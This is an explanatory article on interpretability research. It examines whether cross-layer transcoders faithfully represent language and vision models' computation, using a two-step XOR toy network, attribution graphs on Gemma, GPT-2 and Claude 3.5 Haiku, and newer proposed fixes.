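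The completeness scores are almost equal, which suggests that the CLT explains each step only slightly better and gets its higher replacement score mainly by taking fewer steps. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known sources, about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ of the influence can be traced back to the tokens over a path of 2.3 steps. For the per-layer transcoders, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. Skipping steps can therefore raise a surrogate's replacement score, whether or not the original network skips them.

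The replacement score is also a poor basis for comparison across models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for open CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even though these CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance.

### Merging repeated features

Some of the steps a CLT removes are repetition. In many transformers, the residual stream vector's length grows roughly exponentially with depth. Normalization divides by that length, so a signal from an early layer fades unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt about capitals, which asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these features into features at the first layer.

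If the later layers only amplify a signal, merging them loses little and makes the graph much easier to read. It also avoids a common failure of per-layer transcoders, in which one transcoder in the chain lacks the repeated feature and researchers can't trace the path back past it.

But besides repetition, the per-layer graph for the same prompt showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT's graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if this interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT misrepresents that model.

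### A two-step circuit that a CLT reduces to one

Nobody knows the true sequence of steps in a real language model, so a group of researchers tested CLTs on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand. It has two MLPs and no attention. Its task is to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP computes

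$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second combines them:

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e=1$ and $f=0$. Each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the two MLPs' outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real second MLP does. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer read the original inputs and wrote the outputs of both MLPs. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four each activated when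 one XOR was false.

A formula shows why one step is enough on these inputs. Take the four units

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

with one unit for each choice of signs. Both differences can only be −2, 0 or 2, so a unit is active only if both of its signed differences are 2. The sum of the four units equals $i$ for all 16 inputs.

If an experimenter sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero before the second MLP, the original network outputs 0 for every input, but the one-step version's output doesn't change because it never uses those values. The single-layer model in the product example has the same problem.

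In the online discussion of this work, one reader suggested testing the network on inputs other than 1 and −1, because what matters is whether an explanation holds on unfamiliar inputs. The formula above fails this test. For $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the original network gives $e=2$ and $i=1$, while the four units all give 0. The researchers welcomed the idea but thought faithfulness required more than matching outputs, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still take different steps. The reader replied that he cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

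Another reader pointed out that a single MLP could solve the whole task and asked whether the missing step mattered. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how this network solved the task, and it used two steps. The intervention supports this answer, since anyone relying on the one-step version would have predicted the wrong result.

However, a shortcut is easy in this example because a few features can represent the whole table of 16 inputs. Real text varies so much that a one-step version may need far more features than the original sequence of steps. In that case, the sparsity penalty would favour keeping the intermediate features.

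### Why extra decoders cost little

Training favors the shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the feature's joined decoder vector. Joining $N$ decoders of equal length gives a vector only $\sqrt N$ times as long as one of them, while using $N$ separate features multiplies the penalty by $N$. A TopK transcoder has no such penalty, so training doesn't penalize extra decoders at all.

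The researchers proposed summing the decoders' lengths instead of taking the length of the joined vector. The table compares the penalties for writing to four layers. "Weak" means that the product of $c$, one decoder's length and the feature's activity is 0.1, and "strong" means it is 1.

| Way of writing to four layers | Weak activity | Strong activity |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, joined length | 0.20 | 0.96 |
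| One feature, lengths added up | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Four features with one decoder each | 0.40 | 3.05 |

Adding up the lengths removes nearly all of the discount for weak activity but almost none for strong activity, because $\tanh$ has already levelled off there. This may explain why a reader who tried the change on a CLT for Alibaba's Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers. A penalty that doesn't level off would remove the discount at every strength, but it would also penalize strong activity more heavily.

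### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

If CLTs move work into early layers, their first layers should have more active features than their later ones. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using the same 100 million tokens for both. Each had 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so GPT-2's activations alone don't explain the pattern.

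They compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and from Google's per-layer transcoders over several dozen prompts. Features from every layer contributed about equally in the per-layer graphs, while nearly all of the contribution in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers.

Both results confirm that CLTs shift computation towards earlier layers, but neither shows that CLTs skip steps. Merging repeated features would cause the same shift, because a merged feature sits at the first layer where the signal appears.

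The researchers also looked closely at how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage it has memorised from the MIT License, a standard software licence whose list of permitted actions includes "sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph combined two groups of features, one that promoted forms of "sell" and another that responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing this group made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence. In an invented licence, suppressing it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

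The CLT had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Most of its graph ran directly from features for individual tokens to the output, as if the model had only memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggested that the model relied heavily on general grammar, with memory adding a correction. The two accounts lead to different predictions about how the model would handle a slightly altered licence.

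A reader objected that the CLT might just have missed one feature in one case. The researchers replied that the training loss encourages CLTs to miss features of this kind, and that they were preparing more case studies. They acknowledged that without knowing the model's true steps, they couldn't rule out that the CLT was right and the intermediate stage was an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. That is less likely because intervening on the verb-list features changed the output as expected on text the model could not have memorised.

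### Testing the graphs by intervention

Interventions have often confirmed CLT graphs too. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their graph, one path computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6. The graph therefore captured the separation of the paths better than the exact arithmetic.

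Across 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. Direct links between features are almost certain to pass this test, because the graph and the experiment use the same decoder vectors and filters. The test is more informative about whether the effects travel onwards as predicted. To change the model's output noticeably, the researchers often had to set features to several times the negative of their original value, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

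Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models' responses to the same disturbance more generally. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the original and in the error-corrected replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, affecting the size of the changes more than their direction. They suspect that frozen normalization partly explains this, because the original model rescales a growing disturbance and the replacement does not.

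The larger CLTs reconstructed activations better but matched the direction of these changes slightly less well. Per-layer transcoders had roughly the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was smaller than the CLTs' one layer after the disturbance and, in the largest dictionaries, grew slightly faster after that. Neither a bigger dictionary nor the CLT's better reconstruction made the replacement model respond much more like the original, which supports the prediction that accuracy does not establish faithfulness.

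The error terms can also hide most of an explanation. In one prompt, scrambled text disguised a harmful request. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and the graph contained features related to refusal. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't show what led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues think this happened because the text was so unlike the CLT's training data. This is only one example, but it fits the prediction that surrogates do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

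### Accuracy by layer

The clearest published profile of CLT accuracy by depth comes from an image model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on the image network of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The network is a 12-layer transformer (layers 0 to 11) that processes image patches instead of words. With the best of three sparsity rules, the CLT explained at least 96% of the variance at layers 0 and 11, but only about 86% around layers 7–9.

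The CLT predicted layer 11 almost perfectly, even though the longest possible spans end there. This doesn't disprove the prediction that error grows with span, because the CLT can also use features from layer 11 itself. It can also use more features for deeper layers. With 128 active features per layer, the reconstruction of layer 0 uses 128 and that of layer 11 can use 1,536. A proper test would prevent the CLT from using features from nearby layers, which none of these experiments did.

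For image patches, most of each layer's reconstruction came from features at the same layer. For the summary token, which represents the whole image, the reconstruction came from features at many layers. CLT graphs therefore don't have to be concentrated in the first two layers, as Gemma's are.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the MLPs and measured how often CLIP named the right category for images from ImageNet-100, a standard collection.

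| MLPs replaced | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 70.1% | 68.9% |

Replacing the last five MLPs barely affected accuracy, even though these include the layers that the CLT reconstructed worst. Replacing the early MLPs as well reduced accuracy more, probably because errors introduced there pass through more of the network. The CLT had no clear advantage over per-layer transcoders, and did slightly worse when most or all of the layers were replaced.

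Reconstruction error doesn't follow the same pattern across layers in other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the reverse pattern for CLTs on language models, with middle layers often easier to reconstruct because the first layers are tied closely to the input and the last to the output. In Gemma 2, however, SAE error peaked around the middle. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used per-layer transcoders on a 15-layer chess network and explained more than 60% of the variance at every layer. In *DifFRACT* (2026), per-layer transcoders for an image generator had normalised errors of 0.04–0.23 for the MLPs that process the image and 0.001–0.029 for those that process the text. Each per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP with exactly one stage, so differences in error between these MLPs must come from what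 the MLPs compute or from how the researchers trained the transcoders.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Cross-layer transcoders replace only the MLPs, so an attribution graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it between those tokens.

When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important step, in which attention finds that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When Ameisen and colleagues asked in which year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

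Their interventions can't reveal these gaps because they hold the attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do. Agreement between a graph and an intervention therefore supports only the graph's account of what the model computes once the attention patterns are set.

Lin and colleagues replaced attention as well as the MLPs in their chess network. Each feature of their sparse attention modules has its own attention pattern and carries a single number from one square to another. These modules explained less of the variance in the middle layers than at either end of the network. In one position, three attention features at layers 1, 7 and 8 all passed on information about which squares a bishop controlled. Their output directions had cosine similarities of 0.82–0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Attention modules, like MLPs, can therefore repeat a signal across layers, and anyone building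 a cross-layer version of them would face the same choice between merging a signal and skipping a step.

### Proposed fixes and newer results

The most direct remedy is to limit how far a feature can write. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoders, one for every pair of a reading layer and a writing layer. If each feature could write to only five layers, the CLT would need about 400 sets, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, but it could not jump from the first layer to the last. The researchers who built the XOR network suggested this limit but had not tested it. They also suggested a loss that rewards features for following the activity of the original neurons.

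Another approach is to train on a goal closer to the one that matters. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but got unstable, noisy results. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports more success with a narrower task, in which transcoders reproduce only the difference between the MLPs of an ordinary language model and those of a version trained to reason. The resulting models stayed coherent over thousands of tokens and, for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, came close to the reasoning model's accuracy. The fewer layers the researchers replaced, the closer the output was to the original's, which suggests that each transcoder imitated its own layer instead of correcting earlier mistakes.

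*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes checking any set of transcoders by comparing three ways of substituting them for a model's MLPs: one at a time, all at once with each transcoder given the original model's activations, and all at once with errors passing from layer to layer. Transcoders that exactly copied every MLP would give similar results in all three tests. The paper also introduces a method that breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. At equal sparsity, it did better than both CLTs and per-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction error, though part of its advantage may come from being trained on the model's final output.

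Restricting transcoders to one layer does not make them faithful either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open sets of transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, they measured how the output of each MLP and its transcoder changes when the input changes slightly. In late layers, the MLP with all but its most active neurons set to zero matched the full MLP on this test at least as well as the transcoder did.

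Most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that nearly copied a single neuron. These features were rare in early layers but made up more than half of feature activity in late ones. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activity rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's response to small changes.

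Here too, the less accurate reconstruction gave the better replacement model. After Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, a replacement model built from the most active neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoder version did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were far better at picking out specific two-word phrases. When the researchers looked for a unit for each of 1,500 phrases, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons.
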